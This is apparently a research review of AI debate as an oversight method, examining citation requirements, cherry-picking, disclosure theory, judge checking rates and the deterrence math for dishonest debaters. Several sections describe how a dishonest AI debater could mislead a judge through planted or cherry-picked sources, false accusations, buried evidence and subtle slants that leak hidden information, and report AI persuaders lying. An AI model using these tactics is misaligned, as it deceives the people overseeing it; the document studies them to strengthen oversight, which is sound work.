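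Reliability ratings are more flexible than lists because they let the judge give a poor source some weight. They are expensive for small sites, and *How Generative AI Disrupts Search* suggests that search companies pay for independent evaluations of them. Ratings also usually apply to a whole site, even though a good newspaper sometimes prints an error and a shop sometimes publishes a sound laboratory report. Impostors also have reason to imitate trusted sites. Khan, Amani and colleagues warn that models' preferences for familiar sources leave them open to impersonation, so a tool should verify the web address before it attaches a rating.

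A rating also has to affect the verdict to be useful. In a small experiment reported in *ConflictScore* (2026), a model assessed the trustworthiness of each document before revising its answers, and its score rose from 85.03 to 85.19. Zhang and colleagues had more success with an explicit rule for weighing evidence. With the facts about each source listed in an organized record, two Qwen models showed history effects of about 25 and 18 points. Adding the rule raised both to about 65. A debate that supplies ratings should therefore also include instructions for the judge on how to use them.

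Independent corroboration is the most powerful of these remedies when the sources really are independent. Suppose again that there are two equally likely answers, and that each source is right 70% of the time. If three sources agree and their errors are unrelated, the probability that they are right is

0.7³ / (0.7³ + 0.3³) ≈ 0.93

If two of them copied the first, it is still 0.70. The Pravda sites mostly republish material from elsewhere, such as Russian state media. In the Demos study, the models cited the Foundation to Battle Injustice's material through 437 different links. Miller (2026), in *AI Manipulation*, describes this as one source made to look like many.

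AI judges are badly prepared for unreliable or planted sources. When Schuster and colleagues showed models the same claim twice, from two social media accounts, all of them preferred it to a conflicting claim from a government agency. Showing it twice from the same account had nearly the same effect. When a single copy of the claim listed both accounts as its sources, the models still preferred the agency's claim. They were responding mainly to repetition, and telling them to ignore it usually didn't prevent the effect. Further training reduced the effect by 79% in one small model.

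A tool should therefore merge copies before the judge sees them and trace each claim to its origin. Software can easily find identical passages, but rewritten copies are much harder to recognize. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.4 responded strongly when two reports clearly came from separate observations, but the origins of real web pages are seldom so clear. Demanding corroboration also hurts an honest debater who has only one good study to cite. Several true claims about unusual masks would fail a two-source rule because nobody has repeated the test.

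Dated copies of pages, which a debate on the open web needs anyway, take less effort to provide. They let the judge see that a piece of health advice is from March 2020, or that all the pages supporting a claim appeared in the same week. That pattern is suspicious for an old question about cotton but normal for an event that happened the week before. An old copy can also contain an error that the author has since corrected, so the tool should fetch the current version too and show the judge both.

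## Accurate quotations chosen to mislead

A debater who must cite only reliable sources and quote them accurately still chooses which ones to cite. Sound studies often disagree, so the dishonest debater can usually find one that supports the false answer and omit the others.

### Cherry-picking, context and framing

Cherry-picking means citing accurate evidence for one side while leaving out evidence that would change the verdict. It is easy to confuse with two other ways of misleading people with true statements. One is quoting out of context, which means leaving out nearby text that would change how the passage reads. The other is misframing, which *AVCORP* (2026) lists as a deceptive tactic and defines as presenting accurate information "within a skewed or misleading context".

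Tomkins and colleagues' mask study would be easy to misframe. A debater could write that cloth masks stop up to 55% of particles, while medical masks may stop as little as 52%. Both numbers are accurate, but the first is the top of its range and the second is the bottom, so a judge would think cloth does better. AI models also misframe sources, even without any motive to mislead. *Citing Less Critically* (2026) had six models write citations for existing research papers. About half of the citations that the human authors had written as contrasts lost their critical framing in the models' versions, and most of those became supportive.

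*From Hallucination to Scheming* (2026) puts selective citation and out-of-context quotation in a single category, separate from invented sources. For a citation requirement, it is better to separate the two, because different checks catch them. Reading the rest of the source exposes a quotation taken out of context, and comparing the debater's sentence with the source exposes misframing. Neither check reliably exposes selective citation, because the missing evidence is often in another document.

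Checking each citation can't detect that kind of cherry-picking. Imagine two debates where a debater cites the same two studies for the same claim. In one, eight other studies agree with them, and in the other, eight contradict them. A checker that opens both citations reads the same pages in each debate, so it must give the same result. It can distinguish the debates only if it has information about the studies the debater didn't cite.

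### How far true statements can mislead

In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had people talk with GPT-4o about a conspiracy theory they were unsure of. When GPT-4o argued for the theory and was free to lie, belief in it rose by 11.9 points on a 100-point scale. In a separate experiment, the researchers told GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments, and belief rose by 4.55 points. Arguments against the theories worked about as well with this instruction as without it. About nine in ten of the theories were false, so the instruction mainly weakened the case for false claims, which is the effect supporters of citation requirements hope for.

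A dishonest debater would probably lose less persuasive power under such a rule than GPT-4o did. In 15% of the conversations under the rule, GPT-4o did not argue for the theory, often because it started debunking the theory as it set out the facts. A debater trained to win has no reason to change sides. Where GPT-4o did argue its side, it kept 64% of the effect it had when it could lie. About 6% of its claims were still false, but persuasion doesn't seem to require lies. Even in the experiment without the rule, the most accurate quarter of the conversations raised belief by 11.5 points, almost the same as the average.

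Nobody argued the other side in these conversations. When GPT-4o was allowed to lie, a second conversation correcting its false claims more than reversed the effect. There is much less to correct if the claims are true.

Persuaders who are allowed to lie seldom mislead with true statements alone. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), AI persuaders made false statements in 51% of conversations and misleading but true ones in 37%, but only 1.4% of all conversations contained misleading statements and no false ones. If citations make lying harder, debaters may well rely more on misleading truths. These would be hard to police, because raters agreed less about which statements were misleading than about any other category. Misleading statements were also associated with about 1.6 times the odds of success.

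*WebGPT* reported early signs of selective citation in 2021. The model tended to accept the assumptions built into a question, and its developers expected more capable models and more subjective questions to make the problem worse. In *JANUS*, Giannouris, Kabir and Ananiadou (2026) gave 12 models three favorable and three unfavorable facts about a subject such as a financial product. They asked each model for two summaries, one neutral and one for an institution that wanted people to sign up or agree. When writing for the institution, the models left out almost nothing but changed how they presented the facts.

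Summaries written with the goal still included 98.5% of the unfavorable facts, compared with 99.6% in the neutral versions. But favorable facts came before unfavorable ones in about 11% more of the possible pairs, and the wording shifted toward the goal by 0.2 on a scale from −1 to 1. For example, calling a maximum cost of $8,900 "just $8,900" makes it seem smaller without changing the number. Checking only whether all the facts were present would have missed most of this.

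These summaries had room for all six facts, and the models had no opponent to beat. A debater who may cite only two of ten sources has to leave out eight, so the high inclusion rates are weak evidence of what would happen in a debate.

An opponent can supply what a debater leaves out, unless both overlook the same studies. *When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?* (2026) asked 11 models to choose up to ten papers from random sets of thirty. The most popular tenth received between 23% and 30% of the citations, compared with 16% by chance, and models from different companies mostly preferred the same papers. Eight human experts showed no comparable shared preference. Two debaters built on similar models could therefore give the judge a skewed selection that neither intended.

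### What a skeptical judge can force out

Economists have studied when people with something to hide will reveal it anyway. In *Good News and Bad News*, Milgrom (1981) analyzed a salesman who can conceal any of several pieces of data about a product but cannot misreport them.

The same reasoning applies to a single debater who knows the results of ten studies. If all ten support its answer, it will show all ten, so a judge who sees fewer knows that at most nine support it. A debater with nine favorable studies will then show all nine, because otherwise the judge would think it had fewer. The same is true of a debater with eight, and so on down to one. The judge can therefore assume that any study the debater hasn't shown goes against it, and the debater gains nothing by hiding any.

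This result holds only if communication uses no resources and the judge can detect any withholding. In the example, the judge has to know that there are ten studies. On the open web, nobody knows how many there are, and a debater who leaves one out may not have found it. A judge who treated every omission as an admission of unfavorable evidence would often punish the honest side. In another version of Milgrom's model, the salesman reports the most favorable data and withholds the rest.

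An opponent can make up for what the judge doesn't know. *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1986) examines the common belief that competition between interested parties brings out all the relevant facts, assuming the parties provide verifiable information. A sophisticated decision-maker who knows which facts matter and what the parties want may not need competition. Competition is not generally enough for a decision-maker who is unsophisticated or poorly informed, but if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed, it can reduce or even remove the need for sophistication and prior knowledge.

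According to Gentzkow and Kamenica's *Competition in Persuasion* (2011), all the information comes out if, whatever the truth is, some party wants it known. A debate with one true and one false answer meets this condition, because the honest debater always wants the truth known. The judge doesn't have to know that ten studies exist, since the honest debater will produce the ones that the other side left out. A consultant defending a false answer has no opponent to do this, and in the experiments with stories, these consultants often kept the decisive passage from the judge.

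The parties also have to be well informed, and lying has to be very costly. Vaccari (2023) points out that in many situations people can misreport information at a reasonable cost. Checking whether sources exist and support the claims can raise that cost, so the earlier premises matter here too.

Competition can even reduce disclosure if each party can reveal only part of the truth. Gentzkow and Kamenica give the example of two drug companies that can each publish trials of their own drug but not of their rival's. Each drug has a 20% chance of being highly effective. Half of the customers always buy whichever drug looks better, and the other half buy only if a drug is more likely than not to be highly effective. If both companies stay silent, each sells to 25% of all customers. A company that publishes alone can expect to sell to only 20%, because its results will probably be disappointing,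 while its silent rival can expect to sell to 40%. If both publish, each can expect to sell to 34%. Each company therefore sells more by staying silent, whatever the other does, and customers learn nothing. If the companies could also publish trials of each other's drugs, full disclosure would be an equilibrium.

Both debaters should therefore be able to read and cite all the evidence. In their health debates, Chen and colleagues gave each side only the articles that agreed with it, which put the debaters in much the same position as the drug companies.

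Gentzkow and Kamenica's model also assumes that nobody can obscure the evidence others provide. With unlimited citations, a dishonest debater could bury eight good studies under two hundred links. Limiting citations is the obvious defense, but it would also prevent the honest debater from showing all the evidence.

### Ten studies and four citations

Like Chen and colleagues' equal division of articles, an equal limit on citations can hide the balance of evidence. Suppose eight of ten equally good studies found that surgical masks block aerosols better than homemade cloth ones, and the other two found that they don't. If each debater may cite two studies, the judge sees two studies on each side.

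Every citation is accurate, and both debaters have done the best they can. But with this quota, the judge would see the same number of citations from each side for any split of the studies from 8–2 to 2–8.

The lost information could be worth a great deal. Suppose that each study independently gets the right answer 70% of the time, and that both answers were equally likely at the start. Two studies against two leave the probability at 50%. With all ten studies in view, the odds in favor of surgical masks would be

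(0.7 / 0.3)⁸⁻² ≈ 161

to one, a probability of more than 99%.

The honest debater can do much better when the missing evidence is a single decisive fact. If one of the dishonest debater's two studies had clamped the fabric in a frame, so that no air could leak around the edges, the honest debater could prove it with one citation, by quoting the line that describes the clamping. Proving a balance of evidence takes many citations. If the honest debater just said that eight of the ten studies support its side, the dishonest debater could say the same, and the judge couldn't tell which of them was lying.

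A quota of three would solve the problem here, because the dishonest debater has no third study to cite. If the studies had split six to four, the quota would have to be five. On the open web, though, a debater who runs out of good studies can nearly always find a poor one to meet the quota.

### Rules for hearing part of the evidence

A judge who can hear only a few arguments may reach the right verdict more often by giving them different weights. Glazer and Rubinstein (2001) studied a small model of this problem in *Debates and Decisions*. Five equally important facts each favor one of two sides, and the side with at least three should win. The debaters know all five facts and can't lie, but the judge has time for only two arguments. The facts can fall in 32 ways, and the best rule for choosing a winner gives the wrong verdict in the fewest of them.

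| Procedure | Rule for winning | Wrong verdicts out of 32 |
|---|---|---|
| One debater presents two facts | Any two favorable facts | 10 |
| One debater presents two facts | Both from facts 1–3, or both from facts 4–5 | 4 |
| Each debater presents one fact at the same time | Best possible rule | 5 |
| One debater presents a fact, then the other replies | Best possible rule | 3 |

Accepting any two facts at face value works badly because a debater with only two favorable facts always wins. The stricter rule for a single speaker requires two facts from the same group. Anyone with three favorable facts has such a pair, but most debaters with only two don't.

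In the best procedure, one debater speaks and the other replies, but only certain replies count. Under Glazer and Rubinstein's rule, fact 2 is the only good answer to fact 1. The listener takes any other reply as an admission that fact 2 favors the first debater. People seem to reason this way too. Glazer and Rubinstein asked 58 students to imagine that an opponent had quoted an expert who preferred the opponent's TV channel on Tuesday. The students had equally good reports in their favor for Wednesday and Thursday but could use only one. About 69% thought Wednesday was the better reply, although nothing made it more important than Thursday.

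In a debate about masks, the judge could similarly expect a debater to answer a study of masks on people's faces with another such study. A reply based on loose fabric would suggest that the debater had nothing better. Glazer and Rubinstein also describe a result by Fishman and Hagerty for a single speaker who may present one signal. The listener orders the signals beforehand and takes the choice of the third to mean that the first two were unfavorable. A judge could order studies by size in the same way.

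Glazer and Rubinstein mention another rule that never produces a mistake. One debater names three facts that it says are in its favor, and the other wins only by showing that one of them isn't. This relaxes the ban on lying, since the first debater can name facts that aren't in its favor. With the ten mask studies, the first debater would name six. If the honest debater goes first, it names six of its eight studies, and its opponent can't refute any of them. If the dishonest debater goes first, at least four of its six don't support it, and the honest debater has to expose only one. The judge never reads more than one study. Irving and colleagues use much the same method for counting primes, where a false total has to contain a false part.

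The rule is fragile outside the model. Real studies have mixed results, and the honest debater could lose over one arguable case among the six. More importantly, both sides have to agree beforehand on which ten studies count.

### Showing the judge the balance

The easiest way to show the judge the balance of evidence is to cite a systematic review, which searches for all the studies on a question by a stated method. An honest debater could then cite one review that found the ten mask studies instead of citing each study. But many questions have no review, or only an old one. Where there are several, a dishonest debater can pick the most convenient, or cherry-pick a single experiment from inside a review. The judge should therefore read the review's overall conclusion, not just the line a debater quotes.

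Where there is no review, the rules could require debaters to report their search query, its date, how many relevant studies it returned and how many of those went against their answer. The opponent could then rerun the search and show what is missing. This comes close to meeting Milgrom's condition that the judge can detect withholding. But a debater could try twenty queries and report only the one with the most flattering results. This is easy to prevent with AI debaters, because the search tool can record every query for the judge to see. A debater may still word all its queries to suit its case, so it would be better for both sides to agree on a query before either sees the results.

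A tool could also draw studies at random from the agreed search results. Four random draws from the ten mask studies use up no more of the judge's time than two citations from each side. There are 210 possible sets of four. In 70 of them all four studies favor surgical masks, and in another 112 three of them do, so the true side has a majority with probability

(70 + 112) / 210 ≈ 0.87

The other 13% of draws are ties, and the false side never has a majority. The debaters' own choices would always have produced a tie.

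Random sampling works less well when studies differ in quality, because the sample may miss the only good one. A pool full of copies or planted pages would also produce a misleading sample. The judge probably needs both a random sample to show the balance of evidence and a few citations chosen by the debaters to point out decisive facts and flaws in the sampled studies.

Finally, the judge could search without the debaters' help. Of these remedies, only this one still works if both debaters have overlooked the same evidence. But the judge knows less than they do, and may well search for the phrases that the more persuasive debater has just used. An AI judge also has to weigh what it finds. In an example from *Hidden Commitment* (2026), a model received one document that dated Ireland's independence to 1922 and another that dated it to 1985. It answered from the second without mentioning the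 conflict. A judge that searches should therefore have to report the evidence on both sides before it decides.

### Influence beyond the verdict

A debater who is right can still choose evidence that influences the judge's view of something else. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, imagine a debate about whether a bridge is unsafe. The debater arguing that it is unsafe can win honestly while choosing evidence that hints that the owners neglected its maintenance. The judge is not being asked to decide whether they did, so the opponent may have no reason to contest the hint.

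Holland and colleagues prove that something similar can happen in a mathematical version of debate. One debater makes a claim about the result of a long computation and reports the probability of each step. The opponent can challenge any report, and the judge then tests only that one. Suppose that the debater shifts every report up or down by a small amount Δ, depending on some hidden fact. If Δ is small enough, no single report is wrong enough to challenge, and the debater's chance of winning barely changes. Over *T* rounds, however, the information that the reports carry about the hidden fact grows at least in proportion to

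Δ²*T*

until it levels off. A debater who halves the shift can therefore convey as much by speaking for four times as many rounds.

Their partial remedy is to let the opponent challenge the average of many reports as well as single ones. Averaging cancels most of the random error but leaves a constant shift in place, so over 100 rounds the opponent can detect a shift about a tenth the size of one detectable in a single report. In their analysis, a debater with a true claim and no added shift still wins at least 60% of the time, while one whose shift is large enough to detect wins less than 1% of the time. The remedy gives the judge more work, since the judge has to examine every round in the average, and it would still miss smaller shifts.

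These results are about probabilities in a computation, and no one has tested them on citations. A similar test for citations would compare all the sources a debater cited in a long debate with a random sample from the same search. An advocate's sources will favor its own answer, so the test would have to look for a slant on other matters, such as who was to blame for the bridge.

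## How often judges check citations, and how unchecked ones affect them

The value of a citation requirement depends largely on how often judges check, which could refer to any of four quantities:

1. the share of judges who ever check a citation
2. the share of citations they open
3. the share they read closely enough to compare with the claim
4. the share of errors they notice

These can be very far apart. Suppose ten judges see 20 citations each, and five of them open four apiece, chosen at random. Half of the judges have checked something, but together they have opened only 20 of the 200 citations, or 10%. If they read half of those properly and recognize four out of five errors in what they read, the chance that a given judge notices a given bad citation is

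0.10 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.04

A study that reported only the first figure would make these judges seem careful. Software can easily log the first two quantities, but the third is harder to observe because a click doesn't show whether the judge read the page.

### How often people open sources

Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, had 303 people ask a chatbot ten questions each. The answers came with zero, one or five citations. The researchers counted a citation as checked if the participant hovered over it, which revealed its web address. Of the 197 participants who saw citations, 83 (42.1%) checked at least once. Participants checked citations in 193 of the 1,976 answers that had them (9.8%). Those who checked at least once did so for about two of their ten answers on average.

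The 9.8% figure is a generous count of checking, because hovering over a link shows only the address, not the page. A participant could spot a link to a recipe site under an answer about taxes, but not a real paper that contradicts the claim. About half of the answers had five citations, and hovering over any one of them counted as checking the whole answer. Participants who saw five citations per answer were more likely to check at least once (59 of 101, compared with 24 of 96 who saw one), but they also had five times as many chances to hover over a citation by accident.

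Ouyang and Narechania (2026), in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, also recorded clicks. They asked 12 undergraduates to use nine chat systems and evaluate the accuracy of the answers, without mentioning references. Of the nine, ChatGPT had the highest rates of hovering (about 22%) and clicking (about 12%). Twelve students are too few for a precise estimate. Still, the students opened few sources and were mostly satisfied with the answers, even though they, unlike ordinary users, had been told to evaluate accuracy.

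People click even less when they search on their own. In *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026) studied the March 2025 browsing records of 900 American adults. About 18% of the adults' Google searches produced an AI Overview, a summary with cited sources above the ordinary results. They clicked on a cited source in about 1% of visits to those pages. They clicked on an ordinary result in 8% of those visits, compared with 15% of visits to pages without an Overview.

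The 1% figure may be somewhat too low. The researchers counted only the first three sources in each Overview and collected the Overviews in April, when Google may have cited different pages. But even a rate several times higher would be small. People also have no reason to verify anything in many searches, such as a search for a shop's opening hours.

People question chatbots much more often than they click on links. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (Biswas and Lin, 2026) analyzed 489,283 exchanges from real conversations. When users replied to a checkable claim or recommendation, 28.7% of their replies asked for support or disputed the answer. This is closer to a judge questioning a debater than to a judge opening a source, because the user is asking the system that made the claim. The records don't show whether anyone clicked on a link.

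| Study | People | What counted as a check | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ding and colleagues | 197 paid participants | Hovering over a citation | 42.1% of people, 9.8% of answers |
| Ouyang and Narechania | 12 students | Clicking on a reference in ChatGPT | About 12% |
| Chapekis and colleagues | 900 American adults | Clicking on a source in an AI Overview | About 1% of visits |
| Biswas and Lin | Users in 98,007 conversations | Asking for support or disputing the answer | 28.7% of relevant replies |

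An average can also hide large differences. Biswas and Lin looked at conversations with at least five relevant replies. In the most skeptical tenth, users questioned at least 70% of the answers. A 10% checking rate among debate judges could likewise come from a few who check nearly everything and many who check nothing. A dishonest debater's success would then depend heavily on the judge.

Chatbots often give users no link to check. In the same conversations, about 32% of answers appeared to invoke research, experts or some other authority, but only 1.3% included a web address. The 32% is probably too high, because a small audit found that the program used to detect such language was correct about two-thirds of the time. Some links may also be missing from the records, which would make the 1.3% too low. A citation requirement would at least give users a source to check.

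How a source appears on screen affects whether people look at it. *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) cites earlier studies in which people often ignored clickable links, and others in which they engaged more with evidence built into the answer, for example behind a dropdown button. A debate platform could show the cited passage and its surrounding text next to the claim, so that the judge would still have to read the passage but not click a link.

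### What citations do to people's trust

Ding and colleagues asked participants to rate their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. The average was 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. The difference between one and five was not significant. To see whether the content of the citations mattered, the researchers gave some participants random web addresses taken from other people's questions. In their statistical model, relevant citations raised trust by 0.39 points. Random citations raised it by 0.27 points less, or about 0.13.

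The paper's abstract says that citations significantly increased trust even when they were random. That may be too strong, because a rough calculation from the spread of the ratings suggests that a gain of 0.13 could easily be chance. The safer conclusion is that random citations increased trust less than relevant ones did, although most people never looked at the addresses.

When participants had checked a random citation, their average trust was 7.55, which was not significantly different from the 7.73 for answers without citations. Bad citations therefore had no measurable effect on trust once participants had checked them, and trust in the chatbot's later answers did not fall noticeably either. This is discouraging for premise 5, which requires judges to punish bad citations as well as catch them. But these comparisons rest on fewer than 193 answers, and people may have checked the answers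 they already doubted.

*Human Trust in AI Search* (Li and Aral, 2025) reports a much larger experiment, with 4,927 American adults. Each participant rated nine answers from Google's AI search, on questions such as how often adults need vaccines. One group saw the answers with clickable references, and another saw the same text without them. The references had small but statistically significant effects, raising trust by 0.09 points on a seven-point scale and willingness to share the answer with a friend by 0.12.

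In some of the answers with references, Li and Aral replaced one working reference with a broken link or a link to an irrelevant page. This changed trust by −0.02 points, which was not significantly different from zero. The result was much the same for each kind of link.

The researchers also looked for signs that participants had noticed the invalid references. Participants who saw references spent about six seconds longer on each answer and clicked slightly more often, but the software counted every click on the page, including those on the rating scales, so it's unclear how many people opened a link. Participants spent the most time on their first answer, so an invalid reference should have been easiest to notice there. Yet an invalid reference in the first answer didn't significantly lower trust in that answer or in the whole set.

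The experiment shows that participants did not penalize bad references, but it does not show why. They may not have opened the bad link, may have opened it without noticing the problem, or may have noticed and not cared. Not caring would be fairly reasonable, because the text of the answer had not changed and its other references may have worked. In a debate, a judge who found a bad citation would have more reason to care, because it is more likely to be the only support for a false claim.

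Some evidence supports Nakano and colleagues' fear that citations lend unearned authority, but the measured effects on people are modest. If both debaters cite sources that nobody checks, the judge may trust both a little more and be no better at deciding which one is right.

### How citations sway AI judges

In *Justice or Prejudice?* (2024), Ye, Wang and colleagues tested six earlier models as judges. Each model chose the better of two answers, then chose again after the researchers had GPT-4 invent a source for one of them. Because AI judges sometimes change their verdicts for no apparent reason, the researchers also measured how often each model repeated its verdict when nothing had changed.

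| Judge | Same verdict when nothing changed | Same verdict after a fake citation |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 91% | 66% |
| Qwen2-72B | 90% | 78% |
| GPT-4o | 93% | 79% |
| GLM-4 | 88% | 80% |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 86% | 85% |
| Claude 3.5 | 92% | 87% |

The gap between the two columns roughly measures the citation's effect, and ranges from about 24 points for ChatGPT to one point for GPT-4-Turbo. The figures include changes in either direction, but Ye and colleagues describe judges that openly favored an answer because it had a citation. Fake web addresses had less influence than fake books and quotations.

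A judge's explanation doesn't always reveal what influenced its verdict. *The Silent Judge* (2025) had GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash compare answers labelled as coming from an expert, another person or an AI model. The labels shifted verdicts by 3–7% on one set of questions and by as much as 22% on another, but the judges never mentioned them in their written reasons. The study used labels rather than citations, but its results suggest testing a judge with and without citations instead of relying on its stated reasons.

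Newer models respond to citations in less predictable ways. *Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias* (Khurana, RN and Kumar, 2026) tested seven models on true and false claims about law, medicine, science and general knowledge. The claims came with an invented citation, a real publication or no citation, and the models could not look anything up. The table shows how often four of the models were wrong about true claims, and how an invented citation affected their errors on false ones.

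| Model | Errors on true claims, no citation | Errors on true claims, invented citation | Effect of an invented citation on false claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 32% | 47% | Fewer errors |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 18% | 37% | Fewer errors |
| Gemma 4 31B | 13% | 23% | More errors |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 13% | 16% | No clear change |

Khurana and colleagues describe the errors on true claims as a failure of reasoning "under authority pressure". But Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 mini seem to have become more skeptical of cited claims in general, since both rejected more true claims and accepted fewer false ones when a citation was attached. A judge like this might well hold sound citations against the honest side, rather than simply reward the debater with more citations.

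Real publications also increased errors on true claims in six of the seven models, by up to 16 points. This doesn't show that a relevant citation hurts a true claim, because about half of the citations came from a different field than the claim, and the real publications attached to general-knowledge claims were unrelated to them. A model can reasonably be less confident in a claim about a film when the citation is a medical paper.

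These models couldn't check sources, but they did not rely on a source's reputation. An invented article in an obscure journal had about the same effect as one in a top journal. The citation's wording mattered more, and openings such as "According to" tended to cause the most errors. All seven models were either small or openly available, so the strongest judges of late 2026 may behave differently. The models also assessed each claim without an opponent to dispute the citation.

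### Whether AI judges open links

An AI judge can open every link in a debate quickly and cheaply, but it may not do so unless required to. *Retrieved but Not Read* (2026) gave models identical search results and recorded whether they opened any pages before answering a question. Depending on the model, they opened no pages in 2.6% to 76.0% of cases. When models relied on the short excerpts in the search results, 6.4% of their citations were unfaithful to the source, compared with about 2% when they had opened pages.

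These models were answering questions, and a judge told to verify a debater's sources might open more of them. Still, the range is wide enough that nobody should assume a particular judge does so. It is safer to have software fetch every cited page and show the judge the relevant part. This brings the share of citations opened close to 100%, apart from pages that are blocked or behind a paywall.

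Opening a source doesn't guarantee that the judge will notice errors. Ji's panel of AI agents accepted some unsupported claims even when it had the evidence, and AI judges in Khan and colleagues' debates sometimes believed quotations labelled unverified. Getting AI judges to open sources is therefore easy compared with getting them to use the contents well.

### From ordinary users to debate judges

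The low checking rates for people come from users of chatbots and search engines, so any figure for debate judges is an inference. There are good reasons to expect judges to check more often. Ding and colleagues paid their participants a flat $2, and Li and Aral paid $2.40, with no bonus for finding a bad source. Li and Aral's participants took less than 14 minutes on average to answer a questionnaire and rate nine answers, which left little time for reading web pages.

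Paying judges for correct verdicts would give them a reason to check citations. But if a platform charged them for time spent reading sources, as Michael and colleagues charged their judges for extra rounds, that would discourage checking.

A general warning may not help much. Li and Aral told participants at the start that they might see fictitious information, but found no sign that anyone noticed the invalid references. Training that teaches judges where to look could work better, for example by having them practice on citations with known errors.

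The biggest difference between debate and consultancy is that debate has an opponent who can point the judge to a bad citation. In the example with ten judges, a judge had a 4% chance of noticing a bad citation, mainly because the judges opened so few. Suppose the honest debater says that the mask review concludes the opposite of what the other side claims, and quotes the sentence. If the judge opens that one source and reads the sentence, the chance of recognizing the error is 80%, even if the judge opens no more sources than before. An overall checking rate of 10% could therefore protect judges much better in debate than in consultancy.

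This depends on the honest debater finding the error and the judge following up. A dishonest debater can also use up the judge's time with false accusations. A critic's comments may lead an AI judge to do less checking of its own.

The best evidence would be a log of what judges open during real debates. The experiments with human judges by Michael, Khan, Rahman, Carro and their colleagues could not produce one because their judges had no cited sources to open. A platform that gave judges working links could record which ones they opened and whether they did so before or after the opponent objected. To measure the share of errors judges notice, researchers could plant a few bad citations and count how many the judges reported. Researchers could also ask judges after some debates what a cited page said, to estimate how many sources they had read closely. They would have to ask without warning,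 since judges who expected the question would read more carefully.

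## How much checking is needed to deter a dishonest debater

A judge can deter false citations without catching every one, as long as it catches and punishes them often enough that a debater trained to win does better without them. In the studies of chatbot users, people checked citations in about one answer in ten. Whether a rate like that would deter a dishonest debater depends on how much the debater gains when a false citation goes unnoticed and how much it loses when one is caught.

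### When a false citation pays

Suppose the dishonest debater wins with probability

- *w*₀ if it uses no false citations
- *w*₁ if it uses one and the judge doesn't find out
- *w*d if it uses one and the judge does find out

If the judge finds out with probability *p*, a debater who uses a false citation wins with probability

(1 − *p*) *w*₁ + *p* *w*d

The false citation pays only if this is greater than *w*₀, which means that

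*p* < (*w*₁ − *w*₀) / (*w*₁ − *w*d)

Take *w*₀ = 0.30, *w*₁ = 0.45 and *w*d = 0.05. These values are only illustrative, though 0.30 is close to the false side's win rate in Rahman and colleagues' debates. The threshold is then 0.15 / 0.40 = 0.375, so a judge who detects more than 37.5% of false citations makes them a bad bet. Changing one value at a time gives very different thresholds:

| Situation | *w*₀ | *w*₁ | *w*d | Detection needed |
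|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 37.5% |
| A caught debater always loses | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0 | 33.3% |
| The judge only disregards the citation | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.30 | 100% |
| The citation adds little | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.05 | 16.7% |
| The citation nearly decides the debate | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 70.6% |

If the judge does no more than disregard false citations, a debater caught lying is no worse off than one who never lied, so it may as well lie. If getting caught already means losing nearly every time, a harsher penalty makes little difference. The last row is the most worrying, because a dishonest debater will save its lies for the claims that matter most. A judge who has time to check only a few claims should choose those.

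Deterrence lowers the false side's win rate to *w*₀, not to zero, because a debater who gives up false citations can still cherry-pick accurate ones. The calculation also assumes that checking never rejects a sound citation. If it sometimes does, a debater may be punished even when it is honest, so it has less to lose by lying.

### Random checks and aimed checks

Suppose the dishonest debater cites eight sources, one of them falsely, and a check recognizes a false citation 90% of the time. A judge who checks *k* of the eight at random detects the false one with probability

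*p* = 0.9 × *k* / 8

The detection probability is 0.34 with three checks and 0.45 with four, so the judge needs to check four citations, half of the debater's total, to pass the threshold of 0.375. If the judge checked only 10% of them, the detection probability would be 0.09, and the debater would win about 41% of debates by lying instead of 30%.

Random checks work better against a debater who needs several lies. If two of the eight citations are false, two checks are enough to deter lying, because they catch at least one false citation with probability 0.42. A dishonest debater therefore does best to tell a single lie, on a point that matters to the outcome.

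An opponent can tell the judge where to look. If the honest debater flags the false citation 80% of the time and the judge checks only that one, the probability of detection is

0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72

This one check is more effective than six random ones, and a debater who lied would win only about 16% of debates. Flagging only 42% of false citations would be enough to reach the threshold. But an opponent who can't tell which citation is false has to guess, which is no better than a random check.

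### False accusations

The dishonest debater can flag citations too. Suppose it always accuses the honest side of one false citation, and a judge with time for one check chooses at random between the accusations. The probability of detecting the real lie falls to

0.8 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.36

This is just below the threshold, so a single baseless accusation is enough to make lying worthwhile again. The judge also uses 60% of the checks on sound citations. If the judge wrongly rejects 10% of those, the honest debater is punished in 6% of debates.

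Letting each side make one accusation, and checking both, restores the 0.72. With unlimited accusations, the dishonest debater could use up the judge's time again, so the rules need a limit or a penalty for accusations that fail.

Suppose a debater whose accusation fails wins only 5% of the time, and one whose accusation succeeds wins 95% of the time. A dishonest debater who accuses a sound citation then wins with probability

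0.1 × 0.95 + 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.14

The dishonest debater would have done better to say nothing and win 30% of the time. With these numbers, the same penalty means an honest debater should flag a citation only if it is at least 64% sure the citation is false. That threshold seems acceptable when the debater can open the source, but too strict when the source is behind a paywall. A milder penalty would let the honest debater flag citations on weaker suspicions.

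### Why debate theory expects one check to be enough

In the example about counting primes, the judge settles a dispute about a million numbers by testing one. Irving and colleagues compare this to Go. Whether a first move is best depends on all the games that could follow it, but one game between two strong players is good evidence about the rest. A debate likewise follows a single line of argument, and a debater who abandons its line loses.

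*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) later made the claim more precise by proving that, under certain assumptions, the number of human judgments needed doesn't grow with the length of the work. Its example is a legal contract written by an AI model. A person would have to judge only a small, fixed number of the contract's sentences, however long it is.

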